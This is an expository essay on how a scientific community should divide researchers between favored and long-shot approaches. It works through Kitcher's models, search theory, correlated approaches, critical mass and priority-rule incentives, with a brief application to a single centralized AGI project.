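# How a scientific community should divide effort between favored and long-shot approaches, and what follows for a single AGI project

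## Why a community might want some researchers on the less promising approach

The division of cognitive labor is the way a scientific community spreads its members over the methods, theories and research programs that might solve a problem. Philosophers of science study it because scientists who each choose sensibly can still be badly distributed as a group. If every scientist works on the approach that looks most likely to succeed, nobody works on the alternatives, and the favored approach sometimes fails. Philip Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) opened the modern discussion with a partly invented story about chemists.

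In the early 1770s almost every chemist in Europe held that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston. By 1804 chemists had abandoned that theory for Antoine-Laurent Lavoisier's, which explained burning as combination with oxygen. Kitcher supposes that just before noon on April 23, 1787, the evidence supported the phlogiston theory to degree 0.51 and Lavoisier's chemistry to degree 0.49. At noon Lavoisier performs an important experiment that reverses the two figures. A little while later, once word of the result has spread, every rational chemist switches to Lavoisier's theory.

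Imagine a ruler who directs all the chemists and wants them, as a group, to reach the truth eventually. Kitcher's "philosopher-monarch" would think this "a bad bargain". A shift of two hundredths in the evidence has made every chemist switch theories. The phlogiston theory is still almost as likely to be right as its rival, but nobody is working on its problems any more, so if it is right the chemists will learn this late or never. Before noon, Lavoisier's theory had no rational supporters, and by the rule of the story even Lavoisier should have been a phlogiston chemist. The ruler would prefer that a few chemists read the evidence less clearly and kept working on the phlogiston theory.

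Kitcher notes that the problem remains if rough ranges replace the precise figures 0.51 and 0.49, since a community could still want a minority on a theory whose whole range of support lies below one half. The same conflict can arise when one theory is well ahead. He takes no side on whether scientists share one objective measure of support. He claims only that a community sometimes benefits from dissenters even when everyone could reasonably agree that their theory is the worse one. His historical example is Joseph Priestley, who defended phlogiston long after most chemists had given it up. Priestley was probably unreasonable to persist, but his persistence probably helped chemistry. Another example is the few geologists who kept working on continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s.

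### Approaches and their returns

An *approach* is any method, theory or research program that a researcher can choose to work on. The *favored approach* is the one that researchers agree is most likely to succeed, and a *long shot* is any that they agree is less likely to. Long shots include both Lavoisier's chemistry, with a 0.49 chance of success, and an idea with one chance in a hundred. How finely to divide research into approaches is partly the modeler's choice. Weisberg (2010), in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, divides it very finely, so that two psychologists who study pretend play in children follow different approaches if they use different age groups, props or background theories.

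Suppose a dog has run off and ten friends go to look for it. They agree there is a 60 percent chance it is in the woods behind the house and a 30 percent chance it has gone back to the street where its family used to live. Anyone who searches the right place has a one-in-three chance of finding the dog before dark, whatever the others do. One person searching the woods therefore has a 20 percent chance of finding it, a third of 60 percent. With two people in the woods, the chance that someone finds it is 33 percent, with three it is 42, with five 52 and with all ten 59.

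That series of numbers is a *return function*, which gives the probability that an approach succeeds for a given number of people working on it. It has *diminishing returns*, because each extra searcher adds less than the one before. The tenth person in the woods adds about half a percentage point, but would add ten points as the only searcher on the old street. If all ten search the woods, they have a 59 percent chance of getting the dog back. Their best chance is 79 percent, with six in the woods and four on the old street, and that split is their *community optimum*. But if each friend simply goes where their own search is most likely to succeed, all ten go to the woods, where a lone searcher has a 20 percent chance, compared with 10 percent on the old street.

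Kitcher requires a return function to be zero when nobody works on the approach, rise as people join, and level off at a ceiling that depends on the approach (60 percent for the woods). He concedes in a footnote that adding people can also do harm, for instance when a crowd of observers disturbs the animals they are watching. The probabilities are relative to what the community knows at the time.

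Returns need not diminish from the start. If the old street lay across a river and the only boat took four people to row, the first three volunteers would add nothing and the fourth would add a great deal. Four would be the *critical mass*, the number below which an approach has almost no chance. Kitcher considered both patterns and warned that diminishing returns, with their quick early gains, "may not be at all realistic". A single stubborn researcher is useful if returns diminish from the start, but may waste a career if the approach needs a critical mass it doesn't have.

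### Believing a theory and pursuing it

An obvious reply to the story of 1787 is that scientists can pursue a theory, meaning spend their working days developing and testing it, without believing it. The philosopher Larry Laudan drew this distinction between belief and pursuit in the 1970s. All the chemists could believe Lavoisier while some of them went on working with phlogiston, just as the friends on the old street need not think the dog is there. Since the community cares about who works on what, perhaps individual and collective rationality never conflict.

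Kitcher thinks this is too quick. Presumably, it is rational to believe the better-supported theory because the scientist wants true beliefs. But a scientist who wants true beliefs only for herself should also pursue that theory, since working out a doctrine that is probably false will probably lead her to more falsehoods. She has reason to take up the long shot only once she counts herself as one of many people with a common goal. Kitcher therefore distinguishes a personal intention, that she herself come to hold as many truths as possible, from an impersonal one, that the community do so, including scientists not yet born. Someone who acts on the impersonal intention must accept that she may spend years on an idea that she and her colleagues consider inferior.

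The claim in this argument that pursuing a probable falsehood breeds more falsehood looks too strong, at least where tests take little time, energy or money. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had argued long before, in *§22. The Uncertainty of Scientific Results*, that the best hypothesis to take up is the one that is easiest to refute if it is false, and that this "far outweighs the trifling merit of being likely." In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903) he added that tests take so much time, energy and money that we have to choose which hypotheses to try on grounds of economy, and that putting a hypothesis on the list for trial "commits us to nothing". On this view, even a chemist working alone could sensibly give a week to an unlikely idea if a week were enough to refute it.

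Peirce's rule does not remove the conflict. If every chemist applies it to the same information, they will all choose the same hypothesis again, though a different one than before. Any rule that ranks approaches only on their merits will have this effect when everyone applies it in the same way. A community divides its effort only if its members consider how many others are already working on each approach, differ in what they value or want, or follow someone who assigns them to approaches.

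### Two questions

There are therefore two questions. The first is what division of researchers would give the community its best chance of reaching its goal, and the second is what would bring that division about. Answering one does not answer the other. A community could know that a fifth of its members should work on a long shot and still find no volunteers. It could also have many dissenters without knowing whether it has too many.

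To simplify the first question, Kitcher assumes that all the scientists share one goal and agree on the merits of the approaches, though his general statement of the problem allows them to differ on both. On the second question, he suggests that scientists who want fame, or who are merely loyal to a teacher or a country, might divide themselves among the approaches better than scientists who care only about truth. He also places both questions within the larger ones of how many researchers each field should have and how much a society should spend on research.

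### Forerunners

Peirce had worked out much of the answer to the first question by 1879, when he published a "Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research". The economist James Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, describes the Note as an economic model of how to select research projects and makes a case that it was the first piece of modern scientific research in economics. Peirce explained the idea without mathematics in *§23. Economy of Research*. As knowledge of a subject becomes more complete, further precision is worth less and costs more. An investigator should therefore begin with the study that gives the best return, continue until starting a second would give as good a return, carry on both so that their returns stay equal, and then add a third. The same reasoning is behind the six-and-four split of the party searching for the dog. But Peirce was dividing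 one budget, and he did not ask what happens when each researcher decides alone.

In *The Republic of Science*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) argued that science does very well when each researcher decides alone what to work on. He compared science to a giant jigsaw puzzle that has to be finished quickly. If each helper gets a separate share of the pieces, almost nothing fits together. If they all work in sight of one another, each can respond to every piece the others place, and the group works much faster than any single member could. If one person directs the work, the group is only as effective as that person. Polanyi concluded that an authority that tried to direct scientists from the center would bring progress "virtually to a standstill".

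The jigsaw analogy works better for speed than for long shots. Everyone can see whether a jigsaw piece fits, while a long shot may show no progress for years. Polanyi himself described how scientific opinion pushes people toward what is plausible. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh published experiments which, if correct, would have been more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. Physicists could find no fault in them, but didn't believe them or bother to repeat them. Polanyi thought they had missed nothing. He granted that the same discipline would sometimes suppress good unorthodox work, but he considered the risk worth taking because cranks would otherwise swamp the journals. He relied on the value scientists attach to originality to counter the pressure toward plausibility, but gave no reason to expect the two to balance at the right point.

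In his *Postscript* to the second edition of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1970), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that honest disagreement can divide a community's effort. Scientists share values such as accuracy, simplicity and consistency, but they apply them differently. Einstein found the inconsistencies of the early quantum theory intolerable, while Bohr expected ordinary work to clear them up, and there is no formula for deciding which of them was being unscientific. Kuhn suggested that such differences in judgment may be a community's way of "distributing risk", because science would stop if every scientist treated every anomaly as a crisis, and there would be few or no revolutions if none ever did. D'Agostino (2005), in *Kuhn's Risk-Spreading Argument and the Organization of Scientific Communities*, ranks this among Kuhn's most profound arguments and complains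 that philosophers have neglected it. Disagreement will lead some researchers to work on the long shot, but perhaps far too few, and where the evidence is clear enough for everyone to agree, there may be none.

Patrick Suppes (1982), in *Rational Allocation of Resources to Scientific Research*, asked how a planner should divide funds between fields. His example was Pakistan's research budget for 1966–67, in which industrial, atomic energy and agricultural research shared 56.6 million rupees almost equally. He assumed that each sector has diminishing returns, growing with the logarithm of the money spent, and showed that the best budget then gives each sector a share equal to its weight in the planner's aims. Because a logarithm rises so steeply near zero, this assumption alone guarantees every sector some money. Suppes obtained the weights (0.34, 0.34 and 0.32) by assuming that the actual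 budget was the best one. He presented this as a simplified illustration, called for independent estimates, and doubted that formal theory could ever close the gap between a general model and a practical budget. The calculation is easy once the return functions are known, but any real director would face the same difficulty because there is no obvious way to find them.

### A single directed AGI project

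Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. A *single directed AGI project* would be one organization that carries out the most advanced work toward AGI under one leadership. People have proposed both national and international versions. Today many laboratories decide separately which designs to train and which safety methods to develop, and when one drops an idea, another can still pick it up. In a single project, one leadership would make all of those choices. It could assign enough people to a long shot to reach critical mass, which scattered volunteers may fail to do, but it could also end work on that long shot everywhere with one mistaken judgment. Kitcher's monarch never makes that mistake, because Kitcher gives the monarch "an unerring eye" for the merits of theories. Polanyi would expect the project to stall, though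 his argument concerns science whose end result nobody can foresee, and an AGI project would at least have a stated goal. Separate laboratories can also all choose the same approach if their leaders read the same results and judge them alike.

### What could count as evidence

Weisberg separates theoretical questions, such as which divisions of effort are possible and which motives would lead to them, from empirical ones, such as how scientists actually divide their effort and how much they repeat one another's research. Theorists can use mathematical models to prove that a certain division is best, or that self-interested researchers would settle into it, for given return functions, but not to find the return functions of a real field. Computer simulations drop the assumption that researchers know the odds, and model scientists who know only a small part of the field. Changing the rules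 the programmer gave those scientists can reverse the results.

Experiments with people can test whether anyone behaves as modeled. The experimenter sets the true odds and so can measure how far a group falls short of its best division of effort, but the tasks last minutes and the stakes are small. Publication and funding records cover real careers over decades, and they can show how many scientists take up unusual topics and how the work fares afterward. They can't show what undone research would have found, so they cannot by themselves establish that a field had too few people on its long shots. Historical cases can show who persisted, why, who funded them, and whether their persistence made any difference. But historians write more about the long shots that succeeded than about those that failed, so a collection of such cases is a poor guide to how often long shots succeed.

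## Calculating the best division

Kitcher imagines a community of chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs to rule out structures, or they can guess and build models from something like tinker toys. Everyone agrees that a chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so they all use X-rays, and they are still working on the problem. They would recognize a correct answer as soon as anyone had it, so the community needs only one success. The best division of chemists between the two methods is the one that makes at least one success most likely.

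Suppose there are N researchers, of whom n work on the favored approach and N − n on the long shot. The simpler of Kitcher's two return functions is

pᵢ(n) = pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn))

Here pᵢ is the chance that approach i would succeed with unlimited labor (its ceiling), and k measures how quickly adding people raises the chance of success toward that ceiling. The term e^(−kn) is the chance that n people all fail on an approach that can work. Suppose a community has 100 researchers, k is 0.05, and the ceiling is 0.6 for the favored approach (p₁) and 0.3 for the long shot (p₂). One researcher on an approach that can work then has about a 5 percent chance of success, and fourteen together have about 50 percent.

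Kitcher assumes that the two approaches cannot both succeed, so the community's chance of success is the sum of the two returns:

P = p₁(1 − e^(−kn)) + p₂(1 − e^(−k(N − n)))

To find the highest value of P, differentiate with respect to n and set the result to zero:

k·p₁·e^(−kn) = k·p₂·e^(−k(N − n))

The left side is what one more researcher would add on the favored approach, and the right side is what the same person would add on the long shot. If the two differ, the community gains by moving someone toward the larger one, so the best division has to make them equal. Cancelling k and taking natural logarithms (written ln) gives

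ln p₁ − kn = ln p₂ − kN + kn

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

In the example, n = (5 + 0.693) / 0.1, or about 57. With 57 researchers on the favored approach and 43 on the long shot, the chance of success is 83 percent, against 60 percent if all hundred join the favored approach. The hundredth researcher to join the favored approach adds only 0.02 of a percentage point to the chance of success, but would add 1.5 points by working on the long shot instead. At 57 to 43, one more researcher would add about 0.17 of a point on either approach.

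### When a division is worthwhile

The formula gives an n smaller than N only if ln p₁ − ln p₂ < kN. Dividing the community is therefore worthwhile when it is large, when the approaches respond quickly to effort, or when their ceilings are close together. With only 10 researchers, kN is 0.5, which is less than the 0.693 for ln p₁ − ln p₂, so everyone should join the favored approach. Their chance of success is then 24 percent, compared with 20 percent for an even split.

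Suppose the researchers arrive one at a time. Each of the first fourteen does the most good on the favored approach, though each adds a little less than the one before. The fifteenth would add slightly less than half as much there as the first did, and so does slightly more good on the long shot. After that, new arrivals alternate between the two approaches. The favored approach therefore keeps a fixed lead of (ln p₁ − ln p₂)/k researchers, about 14 here, however large the community becomes. In a community of 1,000, the best division is 507 to 493, even though one approach is twice as promising as the other.

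That near-equality matters less than it seems, because in so large a community both approaches are close to their maximum chances of success under almost any division. Even with 100 researchers, putting 45 to 70 of them on the favored approach gives a chance of success above 81 percent. The large loss comes from assigning no researchers, or almost none, to the long shot.

The ten friends looking for their dog had the same two ceilings, but their best split was six to four because each searcher's one-in-three chance corresponds to a k of about 0.41, high enough that ten searchers get more done than eighty of the chemists.

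The formula can also assign people to an approach that is very unlikely to succeed. If the long shot's ceiling were 0.01 instead of 0.3, the best division of 100 researchers would still put 9 of them on it. Their work would raise the community's chance of success by only 0.13 percentage points, so even a small cost that the model leaves out, such as new equipment, could outweigh the gain.

*Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola 2015) takes up the philosopher Alvin Goldman's objection that Kitcher treats researchers as interchangeable, when a chemist trained on X-rays might need weeks or months of retraining to become good at building models. Suppose everyone in a community of 100 works half as fast on the long shot (k = 0.025 there). The best division is then 52 to 48, which gives the long shot more people than it would get without the handicap. It is now further from its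 ceiling, so each extra person improves its chances more. The community's chance of success still falls, to about 77 percent. In a community of 20, the same handicap would leave the long shot with nobody.

### The same problem in submarine hunting

The calculation predates its use in the philosophy of science. During the Second World War, the US Navy needed to know how to divide a search for an enemy submarine between two areas of sea, and the mathematician B. O. Koopman wrote up the answer in 1946. *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler 1970) shows that a ship wandering at random through the right area finds the submarine with a probability of the form 1 − e^(−kn), where n is the length of its track. The probability that the submarine is in a given area replaces the ceiling in Kitcher's formula. Koopman's solution has the same logarithms and all-or-nothing rule for small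 efforts as Kitcher's.

Hong (2023), in *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan*, gives an intuitive account of how to divide effort among any number of areas. The searcher starts wherever effort has the highest rate of return, adds each other area once the rate has fallen to that area's level, and stops when the budget runs out. Every area that has received effort then has the same rate of return.

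Koopman also showed that a searcher with two areas gains nothing by planning in stages if the only new information is that the search has failed so far. Engler explains that dividing the original effort in the best way, and later the extra effort, puts the same total into each area as planning for both at the start. For the chemists, this means that a second hundred researchers, arriving after the first hundred have failed, should split evenly, because the favored approach has by then lost its advantage. Each approach has about a 20 percent chance of being the one that works, and there is a 59 percent chance that neither does.

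### When both approaches could work

Unlike the possible locations of a submarine, two methods can both be right. For example, X-rays and model-building might each have revealed the structure of the molecule. Kitcher assumes that two methods cannot both be sound. He calls this assumption "nontrivial", but says that it only simplifies the algebra and that similar conclusions follow without it. Whether they do depends on how the two approaches' chances of success are related.

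Let r be the probability that both approaches can work. The favored approach is then the only one that can work with probability p₁ − r, and the long shot is the only one with probability p₂ − r. If both can work, all N researchers are on a sound approach wherever they are, and they all fail with probability e^(−kN). So

P = (p₁ − r)(1 − e^(−kn)) + (p₂ − r)(1 − e^(−k(N − n))) + r(1 − e^(−kN))

The last term does not contain n, so the division has no effect on it. The other two terms have the same form as before, with smaller ceilings, and the same steps lead to

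n = (kN + ln(p₁ − r) − ln(p₂ − r)) / 2k

A community should therefore assign researchers to an approach based on the chance that it works *and the other one doesn't*. Kitcher's formula is the case where r is zero.

If the approaches succeed or fail independently, r is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Then n = (5 + ln 0.42 − ln 0.12) / 0.1 = 62.5, so the best division is about 62 to 38. The chance of success is 68 percent, which is better than 60 percent but well short of 83 percent. The community must also be larger for division to be worthwhile, with about 25 researchers instead of 14.

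Now suppose that the long shot can work only where the favored approach also would, perhaps because it relies on all the same assumptions and one more. Then r equals p₂, the middle term disappears, and

P = 0.3(1 − e^(−0.05n)) + 0.3(1 − e^(−5))

The community's chance of success rises with every researcher who joins the favored approach, so everyone should join it. Kitcher's claim that similar conclusions hold is correct if the approaches succeed or fail independently, but not in this case. The only exception is when the long shot responds to effort more than twice as fast as the favored approach, and then even a researcher working alone would do better to choose the long shot.

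| Chance that both can work | Chance that the long shot can work if the favored approach can't | Best division of 100 | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 57 to 43 | 83% |
| 18% (independent) | 30% | 62 to 38 | 68% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 69 to 31 | 63% |
| 30% (long shot works only where the favored approach does) | 0% | 100 to 0 | 60% |

Only the correlation changes from row to row. Both ceilings stay the same, and putting everyone on the favored approach always gives 60 percent. So knowing that a long shot has a 30 percent chance is not enough to decide whether anyone should work on it.

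A community that isn't sure about the correlation still has some reason to divide its effort. If it splits 57 to 43 and the long shot turns out to depend entirely on the favored approach, it loses 1.5 percentage points, compared with 23 if it puts everyone on the favored approach and Kitcher's assumption turns out to be right.

In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) consider how much promise a community should give up to get projects whose outcomes are less correlated. They remark that basic research sometimes has only one right approach, which nobody can identify in advance, and that the correlation may then be negative, as Kitcher assumes. But they mainly study similar projects, which tend to succeed together. In one version of their model, two teams choose from a line of projects with the most promising in the middle, and projects are more strongly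 correlated the closer together they lie. If each team has a 40 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64 percent when the projects are independent, 52 percent when the correlation is one half, and 40 percent when they always succeed or fail together.

In this model, it is never best for both teams to work on the most promising project. The curve of promise is almost flat near its peak, so a team that moves slightly away from the peak lowers its own chance of success only slightly, but immediately makes the two teams less likely to fail together. The community therefore sometimes does best if neither team works on exactly the most promising project.

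Approaches' chances of success can also be correlated because they all depend on how hard the problem is. In the model in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026), each approach is either good or bad, and breakthroughs arrive at a rate that depends on an unknown difficulty that all the approaches share. Lack of progress on the favored approach then makes the long shot look less promising too, since the whole problem may be hard, whereas under Kitcher's assumption it makes the answer more likely to lie with the long shot.

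### Approaches that need a critical mass

Kitcher's return function for approaches that need a critical mass is S-shaped, rising slowly at first, then quickly, and then slowly again. Let s be the *saturation share*, the fraction of the community that it takes to bring an approach to its ceiling. (Kitcher reuses the letter k for this, which is confusing because a high value now means that the approach responds slowly.) If x = n/(sN) is how far an approach has come toward saturation, then

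pᵢ(n) = pᵢ(3x² − 2x³) while x is below 1, and pᵢ(n) = pᵢ from there on

An approach reaches 3 percent of its ceiling with a tenth of the researchers needed to saturate it, 50 percent with half of them, and 97 percent with nine tenths. Critical mass has no sharp threshold, but a handful of people achieve almost nothing.

Kitcher distinguishes cases by the saturation share, s, again assuming that the two approaches cannot both succeed. If s is below one half, the community has enough people to saturate both approaches and should do so. With 100 researchers, the earlier ceilings and s = 0.4, saturating an approach takes 40 people, so any division that puts between 40 and 60 on the favored approach gives the full 90 percent.

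If s is between one half and 1, the community can saturate either approach but not both. Kitcher notes that in this range the best division never quite saturates the favored approach. The last few people on a nearly saturated approach add almost nothing, so they help more on the long shot. With s = 0.6, saturating the favored approach and sending everyone else to the long shot gives a 60 to 40 division and a chance of 82 percent. Moving six people to the long shot, for a division of 54 to 46, raises the chance to 84 percent. With s = 0.9, the best division is 82 to 18, which gives 62 percent, only slightly better than the 60 percent from putting everyone on the favored approach.

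If s is 1 or more, everyone should work on the favored approach. Write f(x) for 3x² − 2x³, and suppose the community could bring one approach to x and the other to y, or else put everyone on one approach and bring it to x + y. The difference is

f(x + y) − f(x) − f(y) = 6xy(1 − x − y)

This cannot be negative when x + y is at most 1, which means the community is too small to oversaturate a single approach. Concentrating therefore wins even if the two ceilings are equal, and by more if they are not. With s = 1.25, all 100 researchers working on the favored approach have a 54 percent chance of success, while an even split has a 32 percent chance. Dasgupta and Maskin allow for the same exception, favoring parallel projects unless increasing returns to scale outweigh the benefit of diversity.

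If returns diminish from the start, a single researcher who leaves the favored approach raises the community's chance of success by 1.4 percentage points. If returns follow the S-shaped function with s = 0.6, a single researcher who leaves raises it by about 0.02 points, and ten raise it by only 2 points in total.

### Choosing between theories

The molecule problem has an answer that everyone can recognize, but the chemists in the 1787 story had to choose between theories without being able to look up which one was true. Kitcher offers a separate calculation for this kind of choice and describes it as highly simplified.

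Two theories contradict each other and one of them is true. The evidence gives the better-supported theory a probability q₁ and its rival q₂, where q₁ + q₂ = 1 and q₁ is only slightly larger. Both have *anomalies*, problems that a theory must overcome before everyone will accept it. At some later date the community takes stock, and Kitcher puts a number on how good its position is:

- If everyone has worked on the true theory, the community gets u₁, the best result.
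- If everyone has worked on the false theory, it has wasted its effort and gets −u₁.
- If it divided its effort and one theory overcame its anomalies while the other had a fair chance and did not, it gets u₂, which is positive but less than u₁.
- If it divided its effort and the dispute remains open, it gets 0.

The expected value of putting everyone on the better-supported theory is q₁u₁ − q₂u₁. For the divided community, let p be the chance that a true theory overcomes its anomalies once enough people are working on it. Kitcher assumes that p is the same for both theories, that the community is large enough to give both a full trial, and that a false theory never overcomes all its anomalies. The expected value of dividing is then q₁pu₂ + q₂pu₂, which is simply pu₂ because the two probabilities add up to 1. The community should divide if

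p·u₂ > (q₁ − q₂)·u₁

Suppose that q₁ is 0.55, q₂ is 0.45, and settling the dispute after a division is worth half as much as having worked on the true theory all along. The right side is then 0.1u₁ and the left side is 0.5p·u₁, so p must exceed 0.2. For 1787, with q₁ at 0.51 and q₂ at 0.49, p need only exceed 0.04, so one experiment should not have led every supporter of phlogiston to abandon it. If q₁ is 0.75 and q₂ is 0.25, no value of p is high enough, because p would have to exceed 1.

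Much of this depends on the penalty of −u₁. If a community that had worked only on the false theory got 0 instead, putting everyone on the better-supported theory would be worth 0.55u₁ in the example. Dividing would be worth at most 0.5u₁, so the community should not divide. Kitcher's only argument for the size of the penalty is that the effort has been completely wasted, but wasted effort could just as well count as zero. A larger penalty makes more sense if a false theory that everyone has adopted also leads to bad decisions or takes decades to dislodge.

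The assumption that only true theories overcome their anomalies also strengthens the case for dividing effort, because it means a divided community never settles on the wrong theory. Kitcher admits that clever supporters can keep a false theory looking plausible. He says his preliminary work on more complicated versions of the model often gave results close to those of the simple one, but he does not present that work.

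### What the probabilities mean

Kitcher suggests in a footnote that the ceilings of 0.6 and 0.3 might come from the methods' track records. If similar numbers of chemists had tried each method on many molecules and X-rays had succeeded much more often, X-rays would have the higher return function for the new molecule as well. He thinks the models would work under any of the usual interpretations of probability.

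Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, object that a probability of success between 0 and 1 can only be a degree of belief, the odds at which the scientific community would bet on a project. It can't be a frequency, because a research project is new and a community carries it out only once. They argue that it can't be a property of the project either, because a project based on faulty assumptions will fail and one based on good assumptions will succeed. Phlogiston chemists, for example, never had any chance of finding the real principles of chemical reactions, and the biologists who thought that genes were made of DNA were right from the start, whatever their colleagues believed.

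They seem to be right about the ceilings, at least for approaches too new to have a track record. They are less convincing about the rest of the return function. A project with sound assumptions can still fail because the money runs out or nobody happens to try the right thing, and more researchers make such failures less likely. Search theory separates these two kinds of uncertainty. In Hong's account, the probability that the submarine is in a given area is subjective, while the chance of detecting it there is an objective property of the sonar, known from physics or repeated tests. In science, nobody can repeatedly test forty chemists on the same unsolved problem, so k is largely a guess too.

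If the ceilings are only beliefs, the best division is best only relative to those beliefs. Suppose that the favored approach can in fact work and the long shot can't. The 57 researchers on the favored approach then have a 94 percent chance of success, while all 100 would have had a 99 percent chance. If instead only the long shot can work, the 43 researchers on it have an 88 percent chance, while a community that had put everyone on the favored approach would have no chance. The division therefore gives up 5 percentage points in the first case to gain 88 in the second. Hong generalizes the first case by proving that, under mild conditions, whatever beliefs a searcher starts with, there are other beliefs whose best plan has a higher true chance of success at every moment. With two approaches, these are beliefs that put more weight on the right one, so a community that doesn't know which approach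 is right can't use this result.

Muldoon and Weisberg add that if the probabilities are degrees of belief, scientists have no obvious reason to agree on them. Past successes and failures might lead everyone to agree on which of two projects is more likely to succeed, but not on how much more likely it is. After a scientific revolution, they may have no relevant record to go on.

This is a serious problem for any model in which scientists calculate their own best choice, including one where they compete for prizes. It is a milder problem for the optimum itself, because the ceilings enter Kitcher's formula only through their logarithms. A chemist who puts the ceilings at 0.5 and 0.4 would want 52 of the hundred on the favored approach, and one who puts them at 0.7 and 0.1 would want 69. Both want at least 30 people on the long shot, even though they disagree sharply about it. Disagreement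 about the correlation matters more, since someone who thinks that the long shot depends entirely on the favored approach will want nobody on it.

Researchers may also have no idea how much work a problem needs, even to within a factor of ten. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* starts from the assumption that a problem yields completely once people have spent a certain amount of effort on it, and not at all before that. Nobody knows where this point lies. Someone who considers every order of magnitude between a lower limit a and an upper limit b equally likely should put the chance of success after an effort of z at

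ln(z/a) / ln(b/a)

Each doubling of effort then adds the same amount to the chance of success. The whole return curve, including the part that Kitcher's k describes, now consists of degrees of belief.

Suppose the two approaches have the usual ceilings and the same limits, one researcher and a hundred. An extra researcher on an approach adds an amount proportional to its ceiling divided by the number of people already working on it. These gains are equal when researchers are divided in proportion to the ceilings, so the best division is 67 to 33. Suppes found the same proportional rule for Pakistan's research budget, for the same reason. If the community grows to 1,000 and the limits also rise tenfold, the best division is 667 to 333, whereas Kitcher's formula gives an almost even split. For a hundred researchers the choice of curve hardly matters, since a community that split 57 to 43 when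 the logarithmic curve was correct would lose less than half a percentage point.

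## Whether credit and prizes produce a good division

The chemists all chose X-rays because each wanted to use the method most likely to work. Kitcher imagines a neighboring country whose chemists are "ruthless egoists" who want only the prize for finding the molecule's structure. The egoists may do better as a community, because competition makes a popular method less attractive to each chemist.

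### Competing for one prize

Kitcher assumes that if a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of winning the prize. A researcher's chance is therefore the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. If n of the N researchers are on the favored approach, one of them gains by switching to the long shot when

p₂(N − n + 1)/(N − n + 1) > p₁(n)/n

A division is stable when nobody on either approach would gain by switching alone.

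In the earlier example of 100 researchers, with ceilings of 0.6 and 0.3 and k = 0.05, each researcher has a 0.6 percent chance of the prize if they all use the favored approach. The first to try the long shot has a 1.5 percent chance, even though that approach is only half as promising, because nobody else is using it. Others follow until the division reaches 72 to 28, where everyone has about a 0.81 percent chance and nobody gains by switching. The community's chance of success is then 81 percent, compared with 83 percent at the best division, 57 to 43.

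Kitcher also gives the simpler rule that prize-seekers divide themselves in proportion to the approaches' ceilings, which would mean a split of 67 to 33. The rule is accurate only if both groups are large enough to bring their approaches close to their ceilings. It is rough here because 33 people bring the long shot only about four fifths of the way to its ceiling.

Too many researchers stay on the favored approach because they care about their own chance of winning the prize, not how much they add to the community's chance of success. The seventy-second researcher on it raises the community's chance by 0.08 percentage points but has a 0.81 percent chance of the prize. Nine tenths of that chance would otherwise have gone to the other 71.

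In this example, the mistake lowers the chance of success by only 2 percentage points. The loss can be larger when the long shot is less promising, because then nobody wants to be the first to try it. With 100 researchers, the first to switch gains only if the long shot's ceiling is above about 12 percent. If the ceiling is 10 percent, the best division puts 32 people on the long shot and raises the chance of success from 60 to 66 percent, but prize-seekers all stay on the favored approach. This is less of a problem in a larger community, because the favored approach is more crowded. With 1,000 researchers, a ceiling of just over 1 percent is enough to attract someone to the long shot.

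Kitcher applies the same idea to rival theories, where scientists might want to be remembered as early champions of the winning theory. If the community is already divided and large enough to give both theories a full trial, its members end up split between the theories in proportion to how probable each one is. In the story of 1787, 51 of every 100 chemists would work on the better-supported theory and 49 on the other.

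### Getting stuck below critical mass

Prize-seekers can fail badly if approaches need a critical mass. Suppose that returns follow Kitcher's S-shaped function and that 30 of the 100 researchers are enough to bring an approach to its ceiling. A division of 67 to 33 is stable and gives the community the full 90 percent chance of success. But if everyone starts on the favored approach, no one moves to the long shot, because each researcher has a 0.6 percent chance of the prize and would have only a 0.1 percent chance after switching alone. The community's chance of success stays at 60 percent, as it did for the chemists who cared only about using the best method.

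Kitcher's remedy is to let several people switch together. When the head of a laboratory changes approach, the graduate students must follow. Kitcher notes that a laboratory large enough to bring the long shot to its ceiling could solve the problem by itself, but in this example a much smaller one is enough. If eight people move together, each has a 0.66 percent chance of the prize, slightly more than before. A ninth person then gains by joining them, and so do others until the division reaches 67 to 33. If only seven move, each has a 0.59 percent chance and would have done better to stay. Kitcher concludes that some "local autocracy" can make a community more flexible.

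He also warns that large communities are more likely to get stuck, which follows from his assumption that critical mass is a fixed share of the community. In a community of ten where three people can bring an approach to its ceiling, a single defector has a 7.8 percent chance of the prize, compared with 6 percent on the favored approach. If an approach needs thirty people however large the community is, large communities are less likely to get stuck. Once there are more than about 600 researchers, each one's chance of the prize on the favored approach is so small that someone will try the long shot alone. An approach that needs one expensive machine and a team to run it is probably more like this second case.

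### Paying for contributions or for being first

Most scientific problems have no single prize, but science has a custom that works similarly, the *priority rule*, which gives all or nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Someone who finds the structure of a molecule a week after a rival gets very little credit, however talented or hardworking she is. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens proposes that this apparently wasteful rule serves to divide researchers among approaches in a way that benefits society as much as possible.

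Credit for effort or talent would not steer researchers toward particular approaches, because they could earn the same credit on any of them. Strevens considers another scheme, which he calls *Marge*, that rewards researchers for their marginal contribution, meaning how much they add to their own approach's chance of success. Marge gives researchers a reason to leave a crowded approach, where one more person adds little. But researchers rewarded this way ignore the chance that another approach will also succeed and make their own success redundant.

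Whether that matters depends on what a second success is worth. Strevens points out in a later paper, *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), that two cures for the same disease can be worth more than one if they help different patients. If the second success is worth as much as the first, the community should maximize the sum of the two returns, and Marge gives exactly the best division. But determining a molecule's structure a second time adds almost nothing. Strevens claims that the priority rule is especially well suited to problems of this kind, which he considers characteristic of science.

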